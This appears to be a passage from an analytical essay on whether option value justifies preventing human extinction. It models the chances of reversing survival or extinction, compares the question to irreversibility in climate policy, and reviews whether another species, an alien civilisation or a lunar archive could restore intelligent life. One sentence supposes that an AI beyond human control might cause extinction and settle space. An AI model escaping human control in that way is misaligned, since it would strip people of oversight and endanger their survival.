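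Suppose instead that good actors are certain to be in control, and that their future would be worth 100 if the balanced view is correct but −150 if the downside-focused view is correct. Without the option, the expected value is (−150 + 100) / 2 = −25, so extinction is better. With the option, it is (0 + 100) / 2 = 50. The option is therefore worth 75, and it works in every case where it is needed.

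MacAskill's pessimist is likewise unsure about ethics but sure of what humanity will do with the answer. MacAskill's critics worry mostly about who will hold power. Both calculations can be correct, and a real decision-maker will usually have both kinds of doubt.

The example with −150 raises Oswald-Drummond's question about why capable and altruistic people would have a dystopia to escape from. On a strongly downside-focused view, they might have one without thinking of it as a dystopia. Gloor described a "flawed paradise" in which most lives are happy but 1% are constantly miserable. Kind and well-organised people could build such a world and be proud of it. It is close to the best possible future on upside-focused views, but well on the way towards the worst ones on strongly downside-focused views.

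They would end or change it only if they came to hold the downside-focused view themselves. In the comments on Oswald-Drummond's post, one reader doubted that they would, arguing that even a thoughtful humanity might accept enormous suffering for the sake of great happiness, or support severe punishment of outsiders and dissenters. The option-value argument works best when one will make the later decision oneself, but humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what one would have chosen.

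This objection does not arise in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's example because they define the good actors as sharing the values that the person would have after reflection. That definition suits a pessimist who is willing to accept whatever view careful reflection leads to. A pessimist who is already sure of a downside-focused view has less reason to rely on the option, even in a future where altruistic people are in charge.

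### What remains of the option

Gloor rejected only a "naive" version of the argument and gave three reasons for still putting some weight on option value.

The first is that some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after long reflection. Careful descendants might be unable to prevent the worst outcomes, but they would still have something to prevent, as the good actors do in the worked example.

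Gloor's second reason is that our descendants will know more about the world. Discoveries in infinite ethics (how to compare outcomes with infinite amounts of good or bad) or anthropics (what we can infer from our own existence as observers) could change which risks seem most important. For example, our descendants might find a great deal of suffering elsewhere that only a surviving civilisation could relieve. Gloor thought this unlikely because the observable universe appears empty. But if it were true, even a downside-focused person might want humanity to survive, and extinction would have removed the chance to help.

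The third reason is that people's eventual moral views may be correlated with how the future goes. If many people adopt upside-focused views after long reflection, the future will probably contain more of what those views value than we would now expect. In the worked example, the future is worth 47.5 on the balanced view when good actors have a 50% chance of being in control. If learning that people had come to accept this view raised that chance to 70%, the value would rise to 68.5. This correlation makes survival look better to someone undecided between the views, but it does not help anyone escape a bad future.

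Gloor concluded that option value makes preventing extinction considerably, but not overwhelmingly, more important. Option value is not enough to make preventing extinction a top priority for someone with only a small credence in upside-focused views, but it becomes highly relevant once that credence is reasonably large. In MacAskill's model, a far smaller credence of one in 6,700 was enough.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz counted only the decision not to settle space as option value. Their estimate of how good the future would be already allowed for people learning and changing their plans in other ways. In a note, they explained that a perfect estimate of the future's value would already include option value, so it is not a separate kind of value. They discussed it separately because people easily overlook it.

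This matters for Bostrom's version of the argument, which was mainly about steering towards a better future. If a future turns out well because people kept noticing and correcting their mistakes, much of its value comes from their ability to change course, even if they never come close to ending their civilisation. Someone who predicts the future by assuming that present trends will continue has left this value out and should add it, but someone who already expects wise descendants to make the future good would be counting it twice.

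### Small, but not zero

The objection does not imply that the option is worthless or harmful. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought their kind of option value was very unlikely to be negative. It would be negative only if later people tended to hold back for altruistic reasons in exactly the cases where we would have wanted them to go ahead.

Rozendal was less sure, and called the option value "neither clearly positive, nor big", because a few people might end a good future. In the worked example, good actors would produce a future worth 100 if the balanced view is correct, which has a one-in-four chance. If there were a 10% chance that someone would end that future by mistake or for selfish reasons, the expected loss would be 2.5, enough to cancel the option's whole value. A commenter on Oswald-Drummond's post made the related point that keeping options open also leaves open the possibility of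 losing control.

The rule that quasi-option value can never be negative applies only when the person who makes the later choice has the same aims as the one who waits. Someone with different aims may choose badly, and waiting can then be worth less than it would have been without a later choice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz avoided this problem by counting only the cases where people hold back for altruistic reasons.

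The objection is not an argument for extinction either. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought option value was small but still concluded, for other reasons, that reducing extinction risk does good on most of the moral views they considered. Oswald-Drummond said the lesson was not that we should consider increasing extinction risk. Nor does the objection apply to every attempt to keep options open. Another commenter complained that the title of Oswald-Drummond's post could suggest that it does, though the post is only about preventing extinction. Work that makes later people wiser or better coordinated would help them pass Brauner and Grosse-Holz's threshold, and so increase the option value of survival.

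The critics give good reasons to think that people in a bad future would seldom be both able and willing to end it. But even a small chance that they would could matter, because it may still be higher than the chance that anyone would bring humanity back after an extinction that turned out to be a mistake.

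## How the two reversal probabilities decide whether the argument holds

Even if people are more likely to end a bad future than to bring humanity back from extinction, extinction could still have the higher expected value, because expected value also depends on how likely each mistake is and how much value would be lost. A small illustrative model, with invented numbers and not taken from published work, can combine these factors.

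### A small model

Suppose that a future with humanity is good with probability *p* and bad otherwise. A good future is worth *G*, a bad future is worth −*L*, and a world without humanity is worth 0.

If humanity survives, people may later learn which kind of future they are in and decide whether to stop. They stop a bad future in time with probability *s*, and they stop a good one by mistake with probability *f*. A future that they stop is worth 0, as if humanity had died out at the start. Survival is then worth

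S = p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)(1 − s)L.

Here p(1 − f)G is the value of the good futures that people leave alone, and (1 − p)(1 − s)L is the harm of the bad ones that they fail to stop. If nobody could ever stop anything, survival would be worth pG − (1 − p)L. The option value of survival is the difference between these two amounts,

s(1 − p)L − fpG,

or the harm that people avoid by stopping bad futures minus the value they lose by stopping good ones.

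Suppose the future has a 40% chance of being good, and a good future is as good as a bad one is bad (G = L = 100). The table shows what survival is worth for different values of *s* and *f*.

| Chance of stopping a bad future (s) | Chance of stopping a good one (f) | Value of survival | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −20 | 0 |
| 20% | 0% | −8 | 12 |
| 50% | 0% | +10 | 30 |
| 50% | 10% | +6 | 26 |
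| 20% | 30% | −20 | 0 |

Someone who had to make a final choice would prefer extinction, because survival would be worth −20. If people would later stop half of all bad futures and never stop a good one, survival is worth +10 and the option-value argument succeeds. Survival breaks even if they would stop a third of bad futures (*s* = 1/3). Below that, survival still has an option value, but it is too small to offset the −20.

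### Why the average chance of stopping is misleading

Suppose someone considers all the ways the future might go and concludes that people would be able to stop in half of them. This seems to put *s* at 50%, which would be enough. But suppose people could stop in 95% of good futures and only 20% of bad ones. The average is still 50%, since 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50%. In the good futures people have no reason to use their ability, so it adds nothing. Only the 20% counts, and survival is worth

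0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = −8.

If people could instead stop 20% of good futures and 70% of bad ones, the average would again be 50%, but survival would be worth +22. The argument therefore depends on the chance of stopping the future if it is bad. Critics object, as in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, that this chance is much lower than the average chance.

MacAskill's pessimist is 80% confident that new lives are bad. By the same formula, ignoring the small loss from waiting, survival is better for this pessimist only if humanity would stop at least 75% of the time after finding that new lives are bad. For someone who gives the optimistic view a 1% chance, humanity would have to stop about 99% of the time. So a very small credence in a good future justifies waiting only for someone who is almost certain that humanity would stop if the future turned out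 to be bad.

A large option value also does not guarantee that survival is better. If bad futures were twice as bad (L = 200) and people could stop half of them, the option value would double from 30 to 60. But the value of survival would fall from +10 to −20, because the half that nobody stops would also be twice as bad.

### Stopping at random

Suppose later people decided whether to stop by tossing a coin, so that *s* and *f* were both 50%. Survival would be worth −10 instead of −20, and the formula would give an option value of 10, even though nobody had learned anything. When the future is expected to be bad, a random chance of cutting it short raises the expected value of survival. But the coin could never make survival better than extinction, because it would end good and bad futures equally often.

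Rewriting the value of survival separates the effect of stopping at random from the effect of learning:

S = (1 − f)[pG − (1 − p)L] + (s − f)(1 − p)L.

The bracketed expression is what survival would be worth if nobody could stop it. Multiplying it by (1 − f) shrinks it toward zero without changing its sign. The other term depends on how far *s* exceeds *f*, or how much more often people stop bad futures than good ones. If survival would otherwise be worse than extinction, only this term can make it better than extinction. Only this term counts as option value in the strict sense, because it comes from people knowing more when they decide. When *f* is zero, this term is all of the option value.

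### Bringing humanity back on purpose

So far we have assumed that extinction is permanent. Suppose instead that, if the future would have been good, there is a probability *c* that someone later discovers this and restores humanity for that reason. If the future would not have been good, humanity is never restored. Extinction is then worth cpG, and survival is better only if S is greater than cpG.

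At *c* = 10%, extinction is worth 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 in the example. If people would stop half of all bad futures, survival is worth 10, so it is still better, but by 6 instead of 10. The break-even value of *s* rises from 1/3 to 0.4. A 10% chance that survivors would end a good future by mistake would raise it by the same amount, because both chances reduce what humanity gains by surviving when the future is good.

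When *f* is zero, the condition for survival to be better is

(1 − c)pG > (1 − s)(1 − p)L.

The left side is the expected value that we would lose permanently by choosing extinction, and the right side is the expected harm that nobody would stop if we chose survival. Each side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its size and by the chance that nobody corrects it. The table gives the smallest *s* at which survival is at least as good as extinction, still assuming a 40% chance of a future worth 100.

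| Harm of a bad future (L) | c = 0% | c = 10% | c = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None needed | None needed | 33% |
| 100 | 33% | 40% | 67% |
| 200 | 67% | 70% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 94% | 97% |

In the top row, survival has a positive expected value even if nobody can stop it, and it can be the better choice even when it is harder to reverse than extinction. In the other rows, survival has a negative expected value if nobody can stop it, and it is the better choice only if *s* is higher than *c*. So a pessimist should support survival only if a bad future is easier to undo than a mistaken extinction, and usually it must be much easier. Someone with a strongly downside-focused view might be in the bottom row, where even a 90% chance of stopping a bad future would not be enough.

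The model assumes that a restored humanity would achieve as much value as one that had never gone extinct. If half of that value were lost before humanity returned, a 20% chance of restoration would count as only a 10% chance.

### Reversal by chance

A new civilisation might also appear after extinction without anyone having decided that it should.

Suppose that an equivalent civilisation returns with probability *r*. "Equivalent" means that it has the same chance of a good future as humanity has now, with the same stakes and the same ability to stop. Extinction is then worth rS, and the advantage of survival over extinction is

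S − rS = (1 − r)S.

Survival's advantage over extinction always has the same sign as S. If *r* is 50%, that advantage is +5 when survival is worth +10, and −4 when survival is worth −8. Reversal by chance makes the choice less important but does not change which outcome is better. If an equivalent civilisation were certain to return, it would not matter whether we chose survival or extinction.

In the mirror case, an accident later destroys the surviving civilisation with probability *q*, whatever the civilisation's value. If the accident comes before the civilisation has done much good or harm, survival is worth (1 − q)S, which again has the same sign as S. If a returning civilisation would face the same accidents, the two effects combine, and the difference between survival and extinction is (1 − q)(1 − r)S.

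The next table compares a 50% chance of each kind of reversal. In the top row, extinction is permanent and survival can be reversed. In the bottom row, people can already stop half of all bad futures, and extinction can also be reversed. Every figure is the advantage of survival over extinction.

| What can be reversed | No reversal | 50% by chance | 50% by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | −20 | −10 | +10 |
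| Extinction | +10 | +5 | −10 |

Reversal by choice changes the verdict in both rows and reversal by chance in neither, although the probability is the same.

One of three assumptions that matter here is that the new civilisation is equivalent to ours. Suppose survival is worth +10 and there is a 50% chance that a better civilisation, worth 30, would replace us. Extinction is then worth 15, which is more than survival. The replacement might also be worse, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz suspected. If survival is worth −8 and there is a 50% chance of a replacement worth −20, extinction is worth −10, so survival is less bad.

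Another assumption is that accidents are equally likely in good and bad futures. If a cruel civilisation were more likely to destroy itself in a war, bad futures would tend to be shorter. That would improve the expected value of survival without anyone choosing extinction.

The last assumption is that preventing extinction takes no resources away from other good uses. Suppose it uses resources that could have done 6 units of good elsewhere. If survival is worth +10, preventing a permanent extinction would justify using them. But if an equivalent civilisation had a 50% chance of returning, the gain from prevention would be only 5, and the resources would do more good elsewhere. Reversal by chance can therefore change what we should prioritise, even though it cannot change whether survival is better than extinction.

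### Limiting cases

The next table shows the extreme cases, where the role of each probability is easiest to see. It assumes that people never stop a good future and that reversal, where possible, happens by choice and always works.

| What can be reversed | Value of survival | Value of extinction | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −20 | 0 | Extinction |
| Only survival | 40 | 0 | Survival |
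| Only extinction | −20 | 40 | Extinction |
| Both | 40 | 40 | Equal |

If neither extinction nor survival can be reversed, we choose once, by comparing their ordinary expected values. Extinction has the higher expected value here only because the example began with a 60% chance of a bad future. An optimist's estimate would favour survival. Although extinction is permanent, survival has no option value because it is permanent too.

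If survival can be reversed but extinction cannot, survival is better as long as there is any chance of a good future. The option-value argument often seems to assume that this is our situation. Burri's patient is also in this situation, and for them living on was worth 10 points more than dying now. But if the patient could die in only 80% of the painful futures, living on would be worth 8 points less than dying now. Living on is the better choice only if the patient could die in at least 89% of those futures.

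In the humanity example, survival is worth at most 40, however well later people decide. Knowing today whether the future will be good would also be worth 40, because someone who knew could choose survival in the 40% of cases where it is better and extinction in the rest. Decision analysts call this amount the expected value of perfect information. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, a paper on research into global catastrophic risks, treats it as an upper limit on the value of research, since real research leaves some uncertainty. Survivors who sometimes misjudge their future, or cannot act on what they learn, will likewise get less than 40.

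If only extinction can be reversed, the option-value argument supports extinction, because humanity would return whenever its future was going to be good and stay extinct otherwise. This case is hardly realistic, but it shows that the argument supports whichever outcome people could correct if it turned out to be a mistake, whether that is survival or extinction.

If extinction and survival can both be reversed, it makes no difference in the model which we choose now, because humanity ends up existing if its future would be good and not existing if it would be bad.

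The irreversibility of extinction is therefore not sufficient for the option-value argument. In the example where people can stop only 20% of bad futures, extinction is completely irreversible, yet survival is still worse by 8. Irreversibility is not necessary either. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone would restore humanity after a mistaken extinction, and an 80% chance that people would stop a bad future. Extinction is then worth 12 and survival 28. The argument succeeds even though extinction is partly reversible, because survival is more reversible by a wide enough margin.

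### Opposed irreversibilities in climate policy

Economists face a similar problem with climate change. Several concluded from the work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry that governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions more now if they expect to understand the damage better later. But as Sunstein noted, governments can't recover the money they spend on cuts, which is a reason to delay.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined the tension between these two effects. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explained that in Kolstad's models, if pollution is permanent and reducing it involves no unrecoverable cost, then the faster people learn, the less they should emit at the start. If part of the cost is unrecoverable, uncertainty may be a reason to emit either more or less.

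Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, questioned whether the earlier results applied to climate change. In 1980, Epstein had derived conditions under which the prospect of learning definitely favours caution, and others under which it definitely favours the opposite. Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither set. They identified a separate condition that would favour caution, but when they added learning to an empirical model in their working paper, they found that for most parameter values governments should cut emissions less now if they expect to learn more.

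*What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* (Pindyck 2020) gives a numerical example of how the balance can change. A society can spend 6% of its GDP to cut emissions by 80% today, and it can make the same choice again in 40 years. There is a 50% chance that carbon dioxide does serious damage, and the society will know by then whether it does. If it does, the society will want to cut emissions then, whatever it did earlier. The table gives the expected future loss, including the cost of any later cuts, as a percentage of GDP.

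| Assumption | Loss without cuts now | Loss with cuts now | Gain from cutting now | Cost of cutting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's emissions disappear in 40 years | 11.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 6 |
| None disappear | 16 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| None disappear, and cuts cost 8% | 17 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

If half of the carbon dioxide disappears, the society should wait. If none disappears, it should act now, unless cuts cost 8% of GDP, in which case waiting is equally good. The three cases have the same uncertainty about the damage and differ only in the permanence of the pollution and the size of the unrecoverable cost. Pindyck did not claim to know which effect is stronger in reality, because too little is known about the climate and the damage warming would do.

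Carbon dioxide disappears from the air whether or not it turns out to be harmful. This is a reversal by chance, but it still changes the verdict because it reduces the damage from emissions without changing the cost of cutting them. In the model of humanity, an equivalent civilisation that returns after extinction brings back the chances of a good future and a bad one in the same proportion. The climate example is more like the case where preventing extinction takes resources from something else.

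Later work confirms that neither irreversibility always outweighs the other. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2009) describes earlier studies as concluding that ignoring both leads to too little pollution. In the paper's own calibrated model, ignoring both could instead lead to too much. The balance between the two depended partly on how much the environmental policy cost.

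Pommeret and Prieur also describe a simulation by Kolstad in which the environmental irreversibility had no effect. Kolstad represented it as a rule that emissions cannot be negative, which prevents people from quickly removing pollution they regret. With the numbers Kolstad used, nobody ever wanted to remove any. Irreversibility matters only when someone would want to go back. Likewise, the permanence of extinction does no harm in the 60% of cases where the future would have been bad, which is why the model multiplies the loss from permanence by *p*.

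In climate policy, a government can also escape the dilemma by acting early and keeping the ability to change its mind, but the choice between extinction and survival has no such escape because humanity can't go extinct temporarily. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, another paper on greenhouse gases, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

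### What the model leaves out

In the model, reversal is all or nothing, but people in a bad future might be able to improve it without ending it, as Bostrom hoped. Suppose success turns a future worth −100 into one worth 100. The break-even value of *s* then falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and at a 20% chance of success, survival is worth +4 instead of −8. This is a strong reason to take improving a bad future more seriously than ending it. However, the 40% chance of a good future may already include futures that start badly and improve, and these should not count twice.

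Partial reversal can also be worth nothing, as when the widget factory's resale price is low. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considered a $2 billion policy to reduce pollution that a government could later abandon, recovering part of the cost. The government would abandon the policy only if it could recover more than 62.5% of the cost, since abandoning it would increase pollution. Similarly, if ending a civilisation did great harm, people might find that only an extremely bad future was worth ending. They would then let a moderately bad one continue, even though they knew it was bad and could stop it.

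The model also leaves out what happens before people stop. If 30 of a bad future's 100 units of harm have occurred by then, a 50% chance of stopping makes survival worth +1 instead of +10. If more than a third of the harm has occurred, extinction becomes the better outcome again. The harm done before stopping hardly mattered in MacAskill's model, but it would matter much more if most of the suffering came early, or if people took a long time to recognise what was wrong.

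Another simplification is that all bad futures are equally bad. Suppose the 60% chance of a bad future consists of a 50% chance of one worth −40 and a 10% chance of one worth −400. The expected harm is still 60. If people would stop 90% of the milder futures but only 5% of the terrible ones, they would stop about 76% of bad futures overall, which would be far more than enough if all bad futures were equally bad. But the remaining expected harm is 2 from the milder futures and 38 from the terrible ones, so survival is worth exactly 0, no better than extinction.

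The relevant *s* is therefore the share of expected harm that people would prevent, which here is only a third. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's table of good and indifferent actors, this share was about 9%. Someone unsure of the share can use its average. For example, if the share is equally likely to be 0% or 80%, survival has the same expected value as if the share were certain to be 40%, as long as the amount of harm at stake is the same whether the share is 0% or 80%.

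Finally, the model leaves out the people alive today. Extinction in the near future would probably kill about eight billion people, most of whom want to live. On a view that adds up lives, this makes little difference if the future is large, since eight billion is 0.004% of the 200 trillion people in MacAskill's model. Many people would give these deaths much more weight, because they think we owe more to people who already exist than to people who might exist. That extra weight would favour survival even where the model shows a tie, because restoring humanity later would not bring back the dead.

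## Whether extinction could be reversed

Whether survival is easier to reverse than extinction depends partly on what could restore humanity or replace it with something of similar value. Another technological species might evolve on Earth, a civilisation from elsewhere might settle the space that humanity would have used, or someone might rebuild humanity from stored data or cells.

### The time left on Earth

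The Sun is slowly growing brighter, which will eventually end complex life on Earth, either through heat or by leaving plants too little carbon dioxide. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, report that most estimates have given life on land about another billion years, but a recent model raised the figure to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion. When they added seafloor weathering and random changes in the release of carbon dioxide, more than a billion years still seemed likely. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, found that photosynthetic life could last another 1.8 billion years, close to when the Earth would lose its oceans.

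A technological species probably needs oxygen as well as plants. *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (2021) estimates that oxygen will stay above 1% of its present level for about 1.08 ± 0.14 billion years. But *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that permanent human settlement requires at least 53–59% of today's oxygen, and that open fires require about 88%. Earth may therefore become unsuitable for a species like ours well before the last plants die.

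Even so, a billion years is about three times as long as vertebrates have lived on land. The main doubt is whether evolution would produce another technological species, however long it had.

### Carter's argument

As Mills and colleagues recount, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that people had appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. This puzzled him, because nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as a star lasts, that would be an odd coincidence. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts. Most planets would then never produce intelligent observers, but all observers would live on the few planets that did, and they would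 usually have appeared late in their star's life.

Carter explained the long wait by supposing that evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the planet had. Watson (2025) explains in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* that if there are *n* hard steps, the last one comes on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the planet's habitable period. One step therefore fits an arrival halfway through. When scientists shortened their estimates of the Earth's habitable period, the same formula implied more steps, and Carter returned to the question in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

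The estimated number of steps is sensitive to the assumptions. If people arrived 80% of the way through, the formula gives four steps. Watson allowed 1.5 billion years for the planet to change after early steps such as the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, and found that two or three steps fitted best, including the last step, to humans. Recent climate models give the Earth a longer habitable lifetime. If it has 1.8 billion habitable years left, we arrived about 71% of the way through, which also fits two or three steps.

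In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) used the dates of four transitions (the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) to estimate how long each usually takes. They assumed almost nothing about these durations beforehand, giving equal weight to every order of magnitude from the time it takes bacteria to divide up to ten billion billion years.

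With all four transitions included, they ended up about 89% confident that an Earth-like planet has less than a one in 10²⁴ chance of producing intelligent life in time. The observable universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars. Part of this pessimism comes from the starting assumptions, which already implied a 29% probability that the chance was this small.

But those odds are for a planet with no life on it. If humanity died out tomorrow but other animals survived, the planet would still have life, complex cells and sex. The chance that another technological species would evolve could then be vastly higher than one in 10²⁴, and would depend mainly on how hard the last step is.

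### The case against hard steps

Mills and colleagues argued that there may be no hard steps, and that people arrived late because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. Oxygen did not settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago, so the planet has been fit for permanent human habitation for only about the last 9% of its history. The absence of people during the other 91% is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve in a suitable environment.

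Supporters of hard steps also point out that several important innovations seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues replied that an innovation can seem unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first lineage to succeed may also take over the available resources or change the environment so much that no other lineage can follow.

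Their discussion of humans suggests that our extinction might even help a successor evolve. Crows use tools, octopuses show considerable intelligence, and human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives. Humans may then have driven those relatives to extinction, although scientists still debate whether we did so to the Neanderthals. If humans prevent other species from becoming technological, our disappearance would remove that obstacle.

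Some ways of life have evolved again after disappearing. Big Think, a science and ideas website, describes how sea turtles evolved features for eating seagrass several times as suitable habitats vanished and returned. However, a turtle needs to evolve much less to change its diet than an ape does to build a civilisation.

Watson, writing partly in reply to Mills and colleagues, still considered the last step unlikely. He saw no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years, yet we know of only one. Mills and colleagues noted that an industrial civilisation from the distant past might have left no evidence we could recognise, but that possibility gives us little reason to think one existed.

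Observations of other planets may settle part of this dispute. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, whereas Watson expects them to be very rare. But finding that they are common would show only that the earlier steps were easy. We would need to find signs of technology, or understand much better how human intelligence evolved, to know whether the last step was easy too.

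### Odds for the last step

Suppose the last step has the same chance of happening each year. The table shows the chance that it happens again before complex life ends, for different average waits.

| Average wait | Chance in 1 billion years | Chance in 1.8 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million years | 92% | 99% |
| 1 billion years | 63% | 83% |
| 10 billion years | 10% | 16% |
| 100 billion years | 1% | 2% |

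The length of the wait matters much more than the recent changes in the estimated lifetime of the biosphere. If Mills and colleagues are right, the top row is a natural guess, because people appeared about 400 million years after there was enough oxygen. If the last step was a hard one, the answer could be in the bottom row or far below it.

Our own arrival after 400 million years supports the top row only slightly. Suppose that a technological species could appear at any time from 400 million years ago to a billion years from now, and that we can ask the question only because one did. An arrival after 400 million years is then about 1.3 times as likely if the average wait is 400 million years as it is if the average wait is practically endless. The evidence counts strongly against very short waits, but it barely favors moderate waits over enormous ones.

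The conclusion therefore depends mostly on a person's prior beliefs. Someone who began with equal confidence in the 400-million-year wait and the endless one should now put the chance of a successor in the next billion years at about 52%, while someone who began only 10% confident in the 400-million-year wait should put it at about 12%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found much the same when they allowed for the late arrival of oxygen. They assumed that land vertebrates could evolve only after oxygen rose, and intelligence only after land vertebrates. This made rapid evolution more plausible, but they still put over 60% probability on rates so low that intelligence has less than a one in a trillion chance of appearing. That chance includes the step to land vertebrates, which a successor to humanity might not need to repeat.

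This evidence does not rule out either a very high or a very low chance of a successor. If other large-brained animals survive, an estimate between 10% and 50% seems reasonable, though it rests heavily on judgement.

### Why the cause of extinction matters

The odds also depend on what else dies. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours only several million years ago, along with monkeys, elephants and crows. An asteroid like the one that killed the large dinosaurs might destroy most large land animals but leave small mammals. Our ancestors survived that earlier impact, and humans appeared about 66 million years later. In either case, there would be a long time for an intelligent species to evolve again.

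Recovery could be much less likely after a catastrophe that destroyed all animals, because more than one improbable step might have to happen again. Suppose each step takes ten billion years on average. The chance of completing one step in the next billion years would be about 10%, but the chance of completing two in order would be only about 0.5%. If nothing survived, the odds of recovery would fall to those of a lifeless planet with a billion years left.

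Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that some forms of life would probably survive human extinction, unless the cause was one of some cosmic disasters, certain kinds of nanotechnology, or AI that humans had lost control of. Such an AI would probably settle space, so it would replace humanity almost at once, but no later species on Earth would have a chance to evolve.

A successor on Earth might not do as well as humanity could have. Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, compared humanity's chance of surviving in the long run with the chance that new intelligent life evolves multiplied by the chance that it then survives. If there is a 30% chance of a successor, that successor would have to be more than three times as likely as humanity to survive for extinction to improve the prospects of intelligent life on Earth. Tonn's comparison suggested that humans are the best bet for life on Earth,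 but it assumes that long-term survival is desirable, which a pessimist about the future may not accept.

### Civilisations from elsewhere

Intelligent life from another planet could also use the space that humanity left empty. The chance of this depends on how likely intelligent life is to evolve on a planet that starts out lifeless. If Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right, we may well be alone in the observable universe, in which case no one else would come.

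Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' result depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence that the universe contains many observers. They acknowledged that this assumption would greatly undermine their conclusion and make rapid evolution look probable. They did not adopt it, partly because it implies that the universe is almost certainly exceptionally large or infinite, whatever astronomers observe.

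Robin Hanson and colleagues described a more crowded universe in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They argued that humans appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history, given how long many stars will last. Expanding civilisations would explain this, because they would fill the universe and leave no room for species like ours to appear later. Hanson and colleagues estimated that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

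That estimate depends on a model based on few observations, and the civilisations it predicts would be too far away for us to have seen yet. If it is right, human extinction would leave our region empty for a long time, but not forever. Extinction would let other civilisations occupy space that our descendants would otherwise have taken, but it would not cause those civilisations to exist, since they might arrive even if humanity survived.

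### Archives and frozen cells

A new species or a visiting civilisation could replace humanity, but neither would bring back human beings. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed a way to do that in *Surviving global risks through the preservation of humanity's data on the Moon* (2018). People would bury a record of human culture and DNA under the Moon's surface, with markings large enough to attract attention. If a technological species later evolved on Earth, it might find the record and recreate humans. Turchin and Denkenberger thought the record should last about 100 million years, and that an account of how humanity died could help its finders survive.

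The Moon has no weather to destroy such a record, but keeping cells usable is harder than keeping information. In 2024 Mary Hagedorn and colleagues proposed protecting living species by storing frozen animal cells in permanently shadowed craters near the Moon's south pole, where they would stay extremely cold without power. The plan was not designed for another species to restore humans. Natural radiation would damage even frozen cells over many millions of years, so a later civilisation might have to build human DNA from a written sequence.

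Attempts to revive extinct animals still depend on living relatives. In April 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced the birth of three pups that it called dire wolves. Its scientists had made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, and dogs had carried the pups. Many biologists regarded the animals as altered grey wolves. A civilisation trying to revive humans 100 million years from now might have no apes to provide cells or carry a pregnancy. It would also have to raise the first children without human parents.

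A civilisation able to visit the Moon might go on to develop technology that could solve these problems. But deliberate restoration would require that someone exists to find the archive, that the archive lasts, that the finders understand it, that they can create humans, and that they want to do so for the right reason. If each of these five conditions had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of meeting all five would be only about 3%. In the earlier example with a 40% chance of a good future, a 3% chance of deliberate restoration raises the share of bad futures that survivors must stop from 33% to about 35%.

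### Whether anyone would choose to restore humanity

For restoration to count as reversal by choice, the finders would have to do it because humanity's future would be good.

In a footnote to *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, Rozendal conceded that another civilisation might evolve, so extinction may not be irreversible. But nobody could choose to reverse it in response to new information. Any reversal would happen by chance, because whether a successor species evolved would not depend on whether humanity's future would have been good.

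Whoever found an archive could choose whether to recreate humans, but they would probably not base that choice on whether a restored human civilisation would do more good than harm. They might recreate humans out of curiosity, as scientists try to recreate mammoths, out of gratitude for useful information, or because they felt that they owed something to the people who left the archive. They might also create only a few hundred people and keep them in a reserve, which would bring back the species but very little of its potential.

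Suppose instead that the finders were wise, generous and able to predict how humanity would turn out. They would probably be building a good civilisation already, so extinction would have been a much smaller loss than it seemed. Cruel or indifferent finders would have less reason to restore a better civilisation and give it room to grow. Deliberate restoration is therefore least likely where it would be most valuable, much as critics say that survivors are least likely to stop the futures that most need stopping.

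People could try to arrange their own return. Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, described ten ways humanity might end and counted only one as reversible. In that case, people escape a pandemic by sleeping in machines for 100,000 years and wake up afterwards. Akova noted that some would not call this extinction, and under the definition used here it isn't, because the sleepers would carry on human civilisation. Their return would also be planned in advance, so it would be a reversal by choice only if something remained active to find out whether they should return, and could be trusted to leave them asleep if they should not.

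### Why a replacement might be worse

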